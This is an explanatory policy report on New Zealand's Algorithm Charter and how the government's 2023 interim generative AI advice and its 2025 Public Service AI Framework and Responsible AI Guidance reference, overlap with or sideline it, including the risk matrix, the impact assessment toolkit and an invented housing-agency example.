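# The Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand in the government's later guidance on generative AI and AI

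## What the Charter commits agencies to, and who looks after it

The Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand (the Charter) is a voluntary commitment by New Zealand government agencies to use algorithms fairly, ethically and transparently. Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, developed it, and the Minister of Statistics, James Shaw, launched it in July 2020. An agency joins by signing a form that names its chief executive, its chief privacy officer and the senior manager responsible for its algorithms.

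Stats NZ published the *Algorithm Assessment Report* on government use of algorithms in 2018, and the Charter responds to its recommendations, according to data.govt.nz's *Government algorithm transparency and accountability*. A draft with ten points went out for public comment in October 2019, according to Global Government Forum's *New Zealand launches draft algorithm charter for government agencies* (2019). The final text has six commitments. In his launch statement, the Green Party's *New Algorithm Charter a world-first*, Shaw said the aim was to give the public confidence that government uses data safely and effectively. He also called New Zealand the first country to set standards for public agencies' use of algorithms, but France had already legislated for algorithmic transparency, as the law firm Buddle Findlay points out in *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms*, though French agencies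 were struggling to apply the law to algorithms they already ran.

New Zealand chose a softer instrument partly because agencies asked for one. During consultation, several agencies, including some reportedly heavy users of data, objected that they already had policies fitted to their own algorithms and that a general charter would add work for little gain. A 2018 accessibility charter had met similar objections, and officials had made it voluntary rather than dilute it. The Algorithm Charter followed the same pattern. Signatories make a public promise, but the charter has no legal force. The terms of reference in data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021) describe a self-regulating agreement with no enforcement mechanism, sanctions or formal process for monitoring compliance.

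### The six commitments

The full text, data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020), pairs each commitment with the acts that would fulfil it.

1. Transparency: signatories explain clearly how algorithms inform their decisions. This may include plain-English documentation, information about the data and processes (unless the law prevents release), and an account of how the agency collects, secures and stores data.
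2. Partnership: signatories build a te ao Māori perspective, meaning a Māori view of the world, into the development and use of algorithms. It should be consistent with the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs.
3. People: signatories identify and engage with communities that have an interest in algorithms, and consult the people whom their use affects.
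4. Data: signatories make sure that data is fit for purpose by understanding its limitations and by identifying and managing bias.
5. Privacy, ethics and human rights: signatories regularly have their algorithms peer reviewed for unintended consequences, and act on what the reviewers find.
6. Human oversight: signatories name a contact point for public inquiries, provide a channel for challenging or appealing decisions that algorithms inform, and explain what part humans play in those decisions.

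The sixth commitment is the easiest for an outsider to check, because an agency either has a contact point or does not. It is also narrower than its title suggests, since it does not require a person to be involved in each decision. An agency could automate a decision completely and still meet the commitment by naming a contact point, offering an appeal and explaining openly that the decision was automated. The fifth commitment leaves open how often reviews should happen and who is competent to do them. As Johniel Bocacao notes in *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, Canada's directive on automated decision-making is more exact, specifying which levels of impact need peer review and which experts qualify. The Charter is broader than the Canadian rules in other areas, particularly its commitments to Māori and to affected communities. However, it sets aside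 Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should govern Māori data, as a complex matter that needs separate treatment.

### The risk matrix

Signatories promise to assess the impact of the decisions that their algorithms inform, and to apply the Charter's commitments according to the risk rather than in full to every algorithm. Agencies use very large numbers of automated business rules, and Stats NZ judged that applying the Charter to each of them would be impossible.

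The assessment has three steps. First, the agency estimates how likely an unintended adverse outcome is in standard operations: improbable (unlikely but possible), occasional (likely at some time) or probable (likely to occur often). Then it estimates the impact, which is low if it is isolated or not serious, moderate if it affects a moderate number of people or is moderately severe, and high if it is widespread or serious. Finally, it finds the overall rating on a grid of likelihood against impact. The agency must apply the Charter if the rating is high, should apply it if the rating is moderate, and could apply it if the rating is low.

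So the scheme's one "must" depends on the agency's own rating. If the agency rates an algorithm as moderate, the obligation becomes a recommendation, and nobody outside the agency has to agree with the rating.

### What counts as an algorithm

Stats NZ deliberately left a technical definition of "algorithm" out of the Charter. It reasoned that risk has little to do with technique, because a very simple algorithm can do as much good or harm as a complex one, depending on where an agency uses it and on whom. The Charter gives examples ranging from regression models and decision trees to neural networks, and focuses on algorithms that could do serious damage, particularly to vulnerable communities.

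This worked reasonably well for the systems people had in mind in 2020, such as a model that scores applicants or predicts reoffending. Generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content from a prompt) fits less easily. The Charter plainly covers the technology, since generative models are neural networks, but it focuses on decisions. In his post on the launch, *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, Craig Jones of Stats NZ described algorithms as automatic decision-making processes that find patterns in data. A chatbot that drafts a letter or summarises a report makes no decision in the ordinary sense, though its summary may well influence one. It also has no single use to rate, because the same tool can tidy up a diary invitation and condense a benefit claimant's file, which the matrix would rate very differently.

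### The signatories

Twenty-one agencies had signed the Charter at its launch, according to the Green Party statement. By the first review, in December 2021, 27 had signed, more than half of all government departments, including the most significant users of data. The number reached 29 by the end of July 2023, and data.govt.nz still listed 29 in mid-2026.

The signatories include New Zealand Police, Inland Revenue, the Ministry of Social Development and the Accident Compensation Corporation, all of which make decisions about large numbers of people. The Public Service Commission signed after the review. The Treasury and the New Zealand Customs Service are not signatories, although the reviewers had picked Customs for interview as one of the agencies most likely to have high-risk algorithms.

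### The review of December 2021

The Charter included a promise of a review after twelve months, and Stats NZ hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to carry it out. Taylor Fry interviewed fourteen agencies and ten outside experts, including academics in law and computing, specialists in Māori data and the anti-corruption group Transparency International New Zealand. It also sent questionnaires to other agencies, some of which had not signed the Charter. The review could assess how the Charter was working but could not propose changes to its text or voluntary status, which Stats NZ had put out of scope.

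Taylor Fry found "almost universal support" for the Charter. No agency reported that it had stifled innovation, and most signatories had changed something in response, usually by listing their algorithms and rating the risks. This evidence is limited because few agencies had yet applied the commitments to specific algorithms, where the burden would fall, and the reviewers often could not tell whether the Charter had caused a change. One agency known for its sophisticated use of algorithms had not signed because it feared it could not meet the resource demands, although the reviewers thought it might have overestimated them.

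The lack of a definition of "algorithm" had caused problems for agencies. Some had to work out whether each of hundreds of processes was an algorithm. They were unsure about algorithms that inform policy or funding but are never used in individual cases, business rules derived from data, and efficiency tools that do not inform decisions directly. The last category fits most office uses of generative AI quite well, although it was identified a year before ChatGPT appeared. Taylor Fry advised against adding a definition because it might exclude some algorithms by accident, and suggested publishing more examples of what was in and what was out.

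Agencies were more critical of the risk matrix. Most found it simplistic, and some had replaced it with their own tools. Some thought it was too easy to game, and when agencies compared case studies, some believed that another agency had rated the risk of an important algorithm too low.

Taylor Fry's reviewers noted that Stats NZ's role did not formally include overseeing compliance, that agencies had no obvious place to go for advice, and that the public had nowhere to complain about a misapplied commitment. They suggested that government consider an oversight body, perhaps in the office of the official responsible for data, and develop a public register of algorithms, updated annually. They scored their suggestions from one to five for importance and ease. The oversight body and the register both got four for importance, but the register got only two for ease and the oversight body one.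 A community of practice, in which agencies would share examples, got five for importance and four for ease.

The government took up the suggestions in an order that roughly matches those scores for ease. Buddle Findlay describes a three-phase plan that starts with guidance and good practice, moves to transparency and public engagement, and ends with stricter oversight. The first phase produced a toolkit and a community of practice that meets quarterly.

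### The algorithm impact assessment toolkit

Stats NZ published the algorithm impact assessment toolkit in December 2023. Frith Tweedie of the consultancy Simply Privacy created it. It has four parts: a short threshold assessment, a full questionnaire, a user guide to the questionnaire, and a template for the report that goes to decision makers.

The team completes the threshold assessment first, while it is still planning or designing the algorithm. According to data.govt.nz's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* (2023), this assessment replaces the Charter's risk matrix, although the matrix still appears on the Charter's web page. The team answers a few screening questions. One is whether the algorithm is likely to automate, aid, replace or inform an operational or policy decision with a "material impact" on individuals, communities or other groups. Others concern sensitive personal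 information and any form of AI, explicitly including generative AI, that is likely to have such an impact. If the team answers "yes" or "unsure" to any question, it moves on to the full assessment.

An impact is material if one could reasonably expect the decision to affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services in a real and potentially harmful way. A decision-making process with public effect can also meet the test. The team weighs who might be affected and how likely, severe and lasting the effect would be. A machine-learning score that helps to determine eligibility for benefits meets the test, and so does facial recognition for security. Software that turns handwritten archive documents into text does not. It probably would if an agency used it on paper application forms for a public service, because misreading some people's handwriting could cause their applications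 to fail.

That example clarifies the Charter's scope better than a definition would, and it also applies to generative AI. Stats NZ advises that using AI to help write an email needs no full assessment, whether the tool is ChatGPT or a version built into office software. An agency should complete a full assessment where officials could reasonably expect the use to affect people significantly, particularly where inaccuracy or bias is a real risk. The same chatbot may therefore need a full assessment for one use but not for another.

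The questionnaire has about 40 open-ended questions, by Buddle Findlay's count. They follow the Charter's commitments and also cover best and worst cases, procurement, security and monitoring after launch. Stats NZ recommends that engineers answer them together with people who have privacy, legal and Māori data expertise. Someone who understands risk then writes the report, and a named decision maker takes responsibility for deciding whether to go ahead. Completing the questionnaire and report does not make an algorithm acceptable. The agency may also need a separate privacy impact assessment if the project involves personal information.

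The word "must" was dropped along with the matrix. Under the user guide, teams "should" complete the full process, and each agency may adopt all of the toolkit or only the parts that suit it. Bocacao could not find any completed assessment that an agency had published.

### The officials responsible

Several of the people behind the later guidance are system leads, officials responsible for one function across the whole public service. The Public Service Commissioner appoints them under the Public Service Act 2020.

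The Government Chief Data Steward is the system lead for data and looks after the Charter. The role dates from 2017 and belongs to the chief executive of Stats NZ, according to the *New Zealand data governance profile* from ESCAP, the United Nations commission for the region. Colin Lynch has held it since January 2026. The Government Chief Digital Officer leads on digital technology and issues the public service's guidance on AI. That role sat in the Department of Internal Affairs until 1 April 2026, when its functions moved to a new Government Digital Delivery Agency inside the Public Service Commission. The Commissioner, Sir Brian Roche, now holds it. Different agencies have therefore always been responsible for the Charter and the AI guidance.

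The Public Service Commission's *System leads* lists two more leads. The Government Chief Information Security Officer, who heads the Government Communications Security Bureau, can set mandatory security standards, a power with no counterpart in the Charter. The procurement lead, at the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, oversees how agencies buy common goods and services.

Two officials with similar titles but very different powers deal with privacy. The Government Chief Privacy Officer works inside government and helps agencies meet their privacy responsibilities and improve their practice. In May 2024, Internal Affairs proposed abolishing the post, according to a union statement in Scoop's *Private Info Of New Zealanders Will Be Breached By Latest Government Cuts*. The department's final decision that June cut eight privacy roles, according to *Govt cuts teams digitising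 public services safeguarding privacy* (2024) by the PSA, a public-sector union. The Commission's current list of system leads has no privacy lead.

The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster since July 2022, is independent of ministers. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *About OPC* says the Commissioner regulates businesses and public bodies under the Privacy Act 2020, investigates complaints and enforces the law. People who believe an agency has mishandled their personal information can complain to the Commissioner. In 2021, experts told Taylor Fry that people had no equivalent way to complain about a decision informed by an algorithm.

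## The Charter in the 2023 interim guidance on generative AI

The New Zealand government published its first joint advice on generative AI in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT launched and three years after the Charter did. *Initial advice on Generative Artificial Intelligence in the public service* (the interim guidance) is 13 pages long and mentions the Charter once, as a link in a reading list on page 12.

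### The issuers and the audience

The cover attributes the document to the system leaders for data, digital, procurement, privacy and cyber security. According to *DIA Guidance on using Generative AI in the Public Sector*, by the law firm Lane Neave, the Department of Internal Affairs, Stats NZ and the National Cyber Security Centre released it on 26 July. Stats NZ also looks after the Charter.

The privacy leader in that group was the Government Chief Privacy Officer. The independent Privacy Commissioner did not issue the guidance. Stats NZ's *System Map & Work Programme*, a one-page chart from shortly before the release, does not list the Commissioner's office among the bodies that led or supported the work. The interim guidance mentions the office only to give an address for general privacy enquiries and a link for privacy staff. The link leads to the Commissioner's expectations about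 generative AI, published that May. Scoop reported that these had seven points, starting with approval from senior leaders.

The system leads wrote the guidance for their counterparts in each agency, and recommended that those within an agency work together on a policy for its trials and use of generative AI. They called the guidance an interim measure. Officials were about to ask Cabinet to approve a cross-agency work programme on AI, and planned to report back to ministers by early 2024.

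On the day of the release, Peter Hughes, then the Public Service Commissioner, put the Government Chief Digital Officer, Paul James, in charge of AI across the public service. He did this in an email to chief executives, *System Leadership of Artificial Intelligence* (released in 2024). Hughes expected James to coordinate governance and standards, find out how agencies used AI, start a community of practice and work with suppliers on protections. The Minister for the Digital Economy and Communications would oversee the work, whereas the Charter had come from the Minister of Statistics. Hughes did not mention the Charter, although Stats NZ already listed the Charter and a community of practice among its own responsibilities for AI.

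### What the system leads advised

Nothing in the interim guidance is compulsory. Its firmest wording is at the front of the document, where the system leads "strongly recommend" that agencies avoid two practices. The first is using generative AI for data classified SENSITIVE or above, a security classification for information whose exposure could, for example, endanger someone's safety. The second is putting personal information into tools outside the agency's own network, such as pasting a client's file into the free version of ChatGPT.

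A longer group of plain recommendations follows:

- Staff should avoid entering personal data even into tools inside the network, unless non-personal or synthetic (artificially generated) data will not do and the agency has addressed all the potential harms.
- Staff should avoid entering anything that the agency would withhold under the Official Information Act, New Zealand's freedom of information law.
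- Agencies should avoid using generative AI for business-critical information and systems or in public-facing channels, because its outputs can be inaccurate or biased and its workings hard to understand.
- Agencies should block access to generative AI tools on their networks until they have applied the guidance.

The system leads did not define when an agency has "applied" the guidance. *DIA issues its guidance on how to use generative AI in the public sector*, a report from ITP, the body for IT professionals, took "applied" to mean that departments had met the conditions in the document.

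The 2023 interim guidance did not propose a ban and encouraged agencies to run cautious trials. Together with the advice on blocking, this means that an agency should block the tools by default and open them as it puts its controls in place. The suggested uses were small: HR advisers checking job advertisements for bias, analysts translating code between programming languages, developers looking for vulnerabilities, and policy analysts producing impact analysis.

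The rest of the document covers ten "do's", including several procedural steps. An agency should write an AI policy and share it with the Government Chief Privacy Officer. It should complete a privacy impact assessment for any test or use of generative AI, get senior approval for it and send the Chief Privacy Officer a copy. It should also assess security risks, opt out of letting suppliers train on its data where possible, and run trials in sandboxes (closed test environments) with lower-risk data. None of these steps requires an assessment against the Charter.

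### One link for data leads

The reading list has separate headings for data, privacy, procurement and security leads. The Charter is the second of four links under "For Data leads". The other three are the Data Protection and Use Policy, on the respectful use of people's information; Ngā Tikanga Paihere, guidelines based on Māori values for research with linked government data; and the Ministry of Social Development's Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics Framework. The system leads did not explain what the Charter is, which agencies had signed it or what a data lead should do with it.

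Later versions of the guidance did not give the Charter more prominence. The New Zealand Government reissued the full document in September 2023, with "July 2023" still on the cover, and left the Charter link where it was. The main change was that a warning about "open-source AI" was reworded to refer to "publicly available AI", meaning third-party tools outside the agency's own environment that may not have gone through government risk assessment or procurement. This was a sensible correction, because many free tools that worried officials, including ChatGPT, are not open source.

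The New Zealand Government's one-page summary, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, lists the ten "do's" and the main prohibitions but does not mention the Charter. The Charter is also absent from the government's web page of core advice, *Managing the risks of GenAI to the public service* (2023), and from the companion pages, *Understanding the benefits of GenAI to the public service* and *The intention, audience and scope of this guidance*. The web version moved further reading to a separate page of definitions, *What is Generative AI?*, and an official who read only the advice would not have come across the Charter.

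The guidance gives the government's procurement rules more prominence than the Charter. Both come from system leads and appear in the reading list, but the guidance also makes applying the procurement principles one of its ten "do's", with a section on supplier lock-in and contract terms.

### The guidance compared with the six commitments

Much of the Charter's substance is in the interim guidance under other names.

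| Charter commitment | Closest advice in the interim guidance | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Be open about what generative AI is used for and why, and about how the agency handles related personal data | An explanation of how the tool informed a decision |
| Partnership | Work with Treaty partners where Māori data or interests are involved | A te ao Māori perspective as a general commitment |
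| People | Consider social licence (public acceptance), and check outputs for discrimination against women and ethnic, older and disabled people | Consultation with affected people other than Māori |
| Data | Use high-quality training data, and test for bias and for suitability to New Zealand | Very little |
| Privacy, ethics and human rights | Complete a privacy impact assessment, and keep testing and monitoring | Regular peer review |
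| Human oversight | Have accountable people make the decisions, and let the public see and correct their information | A public contact point, a channel for challenging decisions, and an explanation of the human role |

The system leads did not credit any of this to the Charter, and the overlap does not show that they borrowed from it, since most statements of AI principles call for accountability, transparency and fairness.

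The interim guidance goes further than the Charter on two points. It advises agencies to always have accountable people with the right authority and skills decide how to use generative AI outputs. The Charter allows full automation, so a decision left entirely to generative AI could comply with the Charter but go against the interim guidance. The advice on Māori data is also more specific. Agencies should consider whether data is tapu (sensitive or restricted) or noa (free of restriction), how Māori data governance might apply, and whether to share decisions with Treaty partners. The system leads "strongly recommend" working with those partners where Māori interests are at stake, the same wording they use for SENSITIVE data.

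The advice on training data closely matches the Charter but is poorly suited to generative AI. An agency can clean the data for a model it builds itself, such as one that predicts which claims need a closer look, but it can't control what data a supplier used to train a chatbot the agency licenses. For most agencies in 2023, the useful part was the instruction to validate every output before using it.

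The guidance omits peer review. The nearest equivalents are the "robust review" that generated code should get before it goes into a live system, and the copy of the privacy impact assessment that goes to the Government Chief Privacy Officer. The copy lets someone outside the agency see its work, but its purpose is to identify what support the agency needs, and the assessment is about privacy. The Charter's peer reviews are meant to catch unintended consequences of any kind.

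The interim guidance also gives people no way to challenge a decision. The system leads did advise agencies to have processes for people who ask to see or correct their information, but these may not help someone who disputes a decision. Suppose an official uses a chatbot to condense a long benefit application, and the summary underplays the applicant's illness. Every fact on file may be accurate, so the applicant has nothing to correct. They need to be told that a chatbot had a part in the decision, and they need a way to contest it. The Charter promises both. The contact point and the appeal channel are the parts of the Charter that an ordinary person could use directly, whereas most of the paperwork in the interim guidance goes to senior managers and the Chief Privacy Officer.

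### Whether the Charter already applied

The system leads may have included only one link to the Charter because they assumed it already applied. The signatories' promise already covered generative models, and the interim guidance does not release them from it. The system leads also relied on existing arrangements in other areas, advising agencies to apply their normal security processes and their usual approach to Māori-Crown relations. They were writing for the whole public service, including agencies such as the Treasury that had never signed the Charter, so they could not simply have told every agency to apply it.

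The best evidence for this explanation came five months later. In the toolkit's user guide on data.govt.nz, Stats NZ advised that any public-sector use of generative AI should align with the interim guidance, and that high-impact uses should also be assessed under the Charter. Stats NZ clearly saw the two documents as working together. However, this shows only what one of the issuers thought in December, and it appeared in a guide for people who were already following the Charter. People who started from the interim guidance had no comparable instruction directing them to the Charter.

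The system leads may also have thought the Charter had little to add for the time being. An agency that followed all their advice would keep generative AI out of essential systems and public-facing channels, and would rarely use it with personal information. Most remaining uses would rate as low risk on the Charter's matrix, and applying the Charter to low-risk uses is optional. This reasoning holds for job advertisements and code, but less well for policy analysis, which was among the system leads' examples, because a flawed impact analysis can shape a policy that affects many people.

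The other explanation is that the system leads saw the Charter as background for data specialists, and the document's layout supports this. The list for privacy leads omits the link to the Charter, although the Charter's signature form names each agency's chief privacy officer. The Charter also covers appeals and public consultation, which are hardly data-management tasks. In the body of the guidance, the system leads warned that poorly designed algorithms give wrong results and recommended repeated testing and monitoring, but they didn't mention that the government had a charter on algorithms. A sentence beginning "if your agency has signed the Algorithm Charter" would have dealt with the problem of non-signatories.

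The Charter applied to signatories' use of generative AI, but the interim guidance added no duty under it and included no reminder of the duties officials already had. Bocacao argues that Canada handled this better, crediting its government with clearly separating its generative AI guidance from its existing guidance on algorithms, and with reviewing its directive on automated decisions twice after ChatGPT appeared. Bocacao also found that New Zealand agencies adopting AI tools had carried out only privacy impact assessments. The interim guidance called for these assessments, though it may not have been the reason agencies did no others.

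## The Charter in the 2025 Public Service AI Framework and Responsible AI Guidance

The interim guidance lasted about eighteen months. Early in 2025 the Government Chief Digital Officer, Paul James, issued two documents within days of each other. The Public Service AI Framework (the Framework) is a short statement of vision and principles for all AI in government. The Responsible AI Guidance, which replaced the interim guidance, is much longer and covers generative AI. The Charter plays a small part in both documents, and its impact assessment toolkit plays a larger part in the Responsible AI Guidance.

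### Cabinet's choice of the OECD principles

The Framework's principles go back to a June 2024 decision, when Judith Collins, the minister for both technology and digital government, asked a Cabinet committee to settle a national approach to AI. In the Cabinet paper, *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), Collins argued that businesses were slow to adopt AI partly because they did not know what rules were coming. She said New Zealand's privacy, consumer protection and human rights laws already applied whatever the technology, and that new rules written around "speculated harms" could be too broad and hurt productivity. She proposed a "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based approach", with new regulation only to unlock innovation or deal with acute risks, and no standalone AI Act if existing law could do the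 job.

Collins drew the content from the OECD AI Principles, five principles for trustworthy AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. New Zealand and its trusted partners had already adhered to them. Nobody enforces the principles, but adherents are strongly expected to put them into practice. According to the minute MBIE published, the committee agreed to the proposal on 26 June, and also agreed to encourage agencies to adopt AI for its benefits while managing the risks.

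The Charter does not appear in the paper. This is a little surprising, because Stats NZ helped to prepare it, Collins cited Stats NZ's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a source of public trust, and she preferred voluntary instruments. The most likely reason is that she wanted a standard for the whole economy and for dealings with other countries, whereas the Charter covers only the government agencies that sign it.

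The Privacy Commissioner agreed that the country did not yet need an AI law, but worried that the planned work would take too long while organisations were already making decisions about AI without clear guidance. The committee noted the concern.

### What the Framework contains

James launched the Framework on 30 January 2025, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *Public Service AI Framework* (2025). Its vision is to adopt AI responsibly so as to modernise public services and improve outcomes for New Zealanders. The web page, the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Public Service AI Framework*, adapts the OECD's five principles as follows:

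- **Inclusive, sustainable development:** AI should support growth, reduce inequalities and protect the environment, and agencies should address unequal access to technology.
- **Human-centred values:** agencies should respect the law, human rights and labour rights, and provide human oversight throughout the life of a system. Public servants have a right to be consulted about changes to their work.
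- **Transparency and explainability:** agencies should disclose when they use AI, how they developed it and how it affects outcomes, as far as is appropriate. They should also help the people affected to understand how an outcome came about.
- **Safety and security:** agencies should build security in from the start, keep data traceable and manage risks robustly.
- **Accountability:** people with the right authority and skills should oversee AI at every stage, with reporting, auditing or independent reviews.

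The Framework also lists the existing law that agencies must follow when they use AI: the Treaty of Waitangi and the Official Information, Bill of Rights, Human Rights, Copyright, Public Records, Public Service and Privacy Acts. Its six "pillars" set out James's work programme: governance, guardrails, capability, innovation, social licence and global voice (New Zealand's standing with other countries).

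Unlike the listed laws, the Framework does not bind agencies, and the Government Chief Digital Officer still described it as non-binding in June 2026. DLA Piper's *New Zealand's Public Service AI Framework* (2025) attributes this to Cabinet's decision to take a light-touch approach, and contrasts the Framework with the European Union's AI Act, which imposes obligations and large penalties.

Most of the Framework's principles are similar to the Charter's. Human oversight is stronger than in the Charter, which allows full automation, but two of the Charter's other commitments are weaker. None of the five principles mentions Māori, so the Framework covers partnership mainly by including the Treaty in its list of laws. The Framework also says people should be able to understand an outcome but has no provision for challenging it, even though the OECD ties explanation to the ability to challenge.

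### Whether the Framework names the Charter

The one-page version, the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Public Service Artificial Intelligence Framework*, does not name the Charter. The web page almost certainly names it once, in a list of works that informed the five principles, under the heading "Other guiding frameworks and principles". Some stored copies of the page lack the list's entries, but Taiuru (2025), commenting on the page in *My View* eight days after the launch, reported that the Charter was among the frameworks used for guidance.

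Karaitiana Taiuru, a specialist in AI and data governance, added that the Charter "does not appear to be incorporated in any way". This is only one reader's account, but Taiuru had no obvious reason to invent it. Taiuru welcomed the Framework but criticised the Charter as overly tokenistic towards Māori.

The Charter is therefore an acknowledged influence on the Framework, but agencies have no instruction to use it. The page suggests four ways to apply the Framework: guiding AI projects, writing policies, training staff and evaluating AI initiatives. In each case, the standard is the Framework itself. An official could reasonably conclude that the Framework had absorbed the Charter.

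### The Charter in the Responsible AI Guidance

On 3 February, FBTech's *Public Service Safely Adopting AI* (2025) reported on the guidance. According to the government release on Scoop, the Framework "sits above" the guidance. The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service* (2025) is meant to help agencies "explore and adopt" generative AI. Its print version has about 40 pages, three times the length of the interim guidance. In 2023 the system leads advised agencies to keep generative AI out of public-facing channels, but the new list of opportunities includes chatbots for the public.

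James named the Framework and the OECD's AI system lifecycle, which runs from planning to monitoring, as documents for agencies to read together with the guidance. The Charter comes up once, at the end of the section on accountability, as further reading for anyone who wants "a framework to understand high-risk algorithms". This description is odd because the part of the Charter that helps an agency identify a high-risk algorithm is the matrix, which Stats NZ's toolkit had already replaced. Most of the Charter concerns what to do once an agency has identified one. The description leaves this out, along with the agencies that have already promised to do it.

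The toolkit is linked in three places: in the governance section, beside the Privacy Commissioner's material on privacy impact assessments; after the advice that an AI impact assessment "will help you to make responsible choices" on a significant piece of work; and next to the Charter. Since the toolkit's questions follow the Charter's commitments, an agency that completes them is working through the Charter, whether or not it signed and perhaps without noticing. This is an improvement on 2023, when the only link was in a reading list for data leads. But the links create no duty, because James only encouraged agencies to assess risk and offered the toolkit to help them. A signatory's obligation still comes entirely from its own signature.

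Unlike the interim version, the guidance also says that an agency's policies should explain how the public can challenge outcomes that involve generative AI. James strongly recommended that agencies publish a register of their uses, and recommended that each appoint a senior official to lead adoption. That official is a contact for colleagues and James's team, but the guidance has no equivalent of the Charter's contact point for the public or its regular peer review.

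The wording on Māori interests is softer than before. The system leads had strongly recommended working with Treaty partners where those interests were at stake. James recommended following existing approaches to Māori-Crown relations and exploring shared decisions "where sensible".

### The assurance regime and the work programme

In a 2024 paper, Collins promised a new "Assurance Model" for AI in the public service. In the February 2025 guidance, James said his team was developing it with agencies. It would cover all forms of AI and vary with the type of AI and the risk. He defined assurance as an independent assessment of an agency's governance, risk management and controls. Such an assessment could provide the outside check that the Charter's risk ratings lack.

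Victoria University of Wellington's *AI Assurance Report*, written to advise Internal Affairs on the scope of the regime, includes questions about what the compliance tests should be and who should carry them out.

In January 2026 the government announced a two-year AI work programme (Alvaro, 2026, *New Zealand unveils AI efficiency program for public service industry*). The Government Chief Digital Officer lists 15 initiatives in four areas. Only two fall under "safe and responsible AI": an assurance model with its own toolkit, and standard certification for safety and security. Most of the others promote uptake, including an innovation lab, training for executives and an AI assistant for finding government services.

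*Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, 2026) gives 2027 as the date for the assurance model. In September 2026, more than two years after the Cabinet paper, the Government Chief Digital Officer's online guidance still described the regime as under development.

The Charter's position could depend a good deal on what the work programme produces. The programme follows the Framework and the Responsible AI Guidance, and its description does not mention the Charter. James recommended that agencies carry out risk assessments "while the regime is under development", and they currently use the Stats NZ toolkit for this. If the new assurance toolkit has its own forms, agencies may stop using the Stats NZ ones, and the Charter would lose its main means of influencing work on AI. Officials could instead build on the existing toolkit. Encouragingly, as Bocacao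 and colleagues point out, Frith Tweedie, who created the Stats NZ toolkit, has joined the Chief Digital Officer's expert advisory panel on AI. The panel has no oversight powers, however.

### A constructed example: two tools

In an invented example, a housing agency that has signed the Charter wants two generative AI tools. The first summarises phone calls. Staff correct each summary before filing it, and use it only to remember what the caller wanted. The second reads applications for emergency housing and ranks the applicants by need. Staff work down the list, and there are fewer places than applicants.

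| Step | Call-summarising tool | Applicant-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Charter's risk matrix | Harm is improbable because staff check the summaries, and the impact is low because the usual cost is a repeated call. The rating is low, so the agency *could* apply the Charter. | Harm is probable because the tool will often misjudge unusual cases, and the impact is high because a bad ranking may leave a family without shelter. The rating is high, so the agency *must* apply the Charter. |
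| Threshold assessment | The tool informs no decision with a material impact. But callers talk about illness and debt, and if the team answers "yes" or "unsure" on sensitive information, it *should* do a full assessment. | The tool informs a decision with a material impact, so the team *should* do a full assessment. |
| 2025 guidance | Automated notes of calls are on the list of opportunities. The agency should assess privacy, have people check the output and record the use in a public register. | The same steps apply. The agency should also keep a person involved in decisions, apply its own controls for high-risk uses and let applicants challenge the outcome. The toolkit "will help". |

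The threshold assessment may flag the call tool even though the matrix gives it a low rating, so the newer test covers more systems, though its wording is weaker. Either result can change over time. Suppose that a year later, busy staff start deciding applications from the call summaries. The software is the same, but an error can now deprive someone of a home, so the original low rating is no longer right. The guidance is useful here because it calls for monitoring unintended impacts throughout a system's life.

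The guidance is less useful on the ranking tool. In one short scenario, an official uses generative AI to gather information for decisions about "who to prioritise for support". The official asks an expert or members of the community to test the information, checks the sources and goes ahead. The scenario includes no impact assessment and no notice to the people waiting for support, although these decisions would clearly have a material impact on them. A link to the toolkit would have been most useful here.

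The agency might also build the ranking tool as a conventional statistical model, as agencies did for years before ChatGPT. The Responsible AI Guidance would then not apply, because it covers generative AI. The Framework would still apply, but only as principles. The Charter and its toolkit would be the only government-wide documents discussed here with detailed steps for a tool that helps decide who gets a home.

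### Two overlapping sets of guidance

In a white paper, Johniel Bocacao, Ali Knott and Andrew Lensen argue that the Charter and the Chief Digital Officer's documents now overlap heavily, that each leaves out useful parts of the other, and that agencies waste effort interpreting both. Bocacao, who based the paper on a master's thesis at Victoria University, also works at the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), a Charter signatory that has to deal with both.

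ACC's handling of claims shows how the three documents differ in scope. When a claim arrives, ACC uses hand-written rules to search the accident description for particular terms. A statistical model then accepts the claim or holds it for a person to assess. If the claimant later phones, a generative model probably transcribes the call. The Charter covers all three systems, the Framework covers the two that use AI, and the Responsible AI Guidance covers only the generative model.

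The white paper's more specific complaints about the guidance are mostly accurate, but some matter more than others. The guidance does not mention the Treaty of Waitangi or the Human Rights Act. It mentions official information requests only as a task that AI could speed up, although the law behind those requests also gives people a right to reasons for decisions about themselves. These are serious omissions. It matters less that the guidance names the Privacy Act only once, since it has a whole section on privacy. The white paper also objects that the guidance follows the OECD's principles instead of the Framework's, but the two sets match almost one for one.

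Critics are right that the two sets overlap on transparency, human oversight, bias and engagement with Māori, which both cover in different words. They do not overlap on impact assessment, at least until the assurance toolkit appears, because James linked to Stats NZ's forms instead of writing his own. However, the cross-references are poor in both directions. In 2023 Stats NZ directed users of its toolkit to the interim guidance, which the 2025 guidance has since replaced.

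The closest thing to a government answer to the white paper's criticism came a year earlier, in the guidance. James wrote there that his team was working with other agencies to keep advice consistent and reduce duplication, with MBIE responsible for AI in business and Stats NZ (which the guidance calls the "Ministry of Statistics") responsible for data. This division fits how agencies are organised better than it fits the technology, since a chatbot that reads client files is both a digital system and a use of data. The 2026 work programme also promises consolidated resources with less duplication, which suggests that officials accept part of the criticism.

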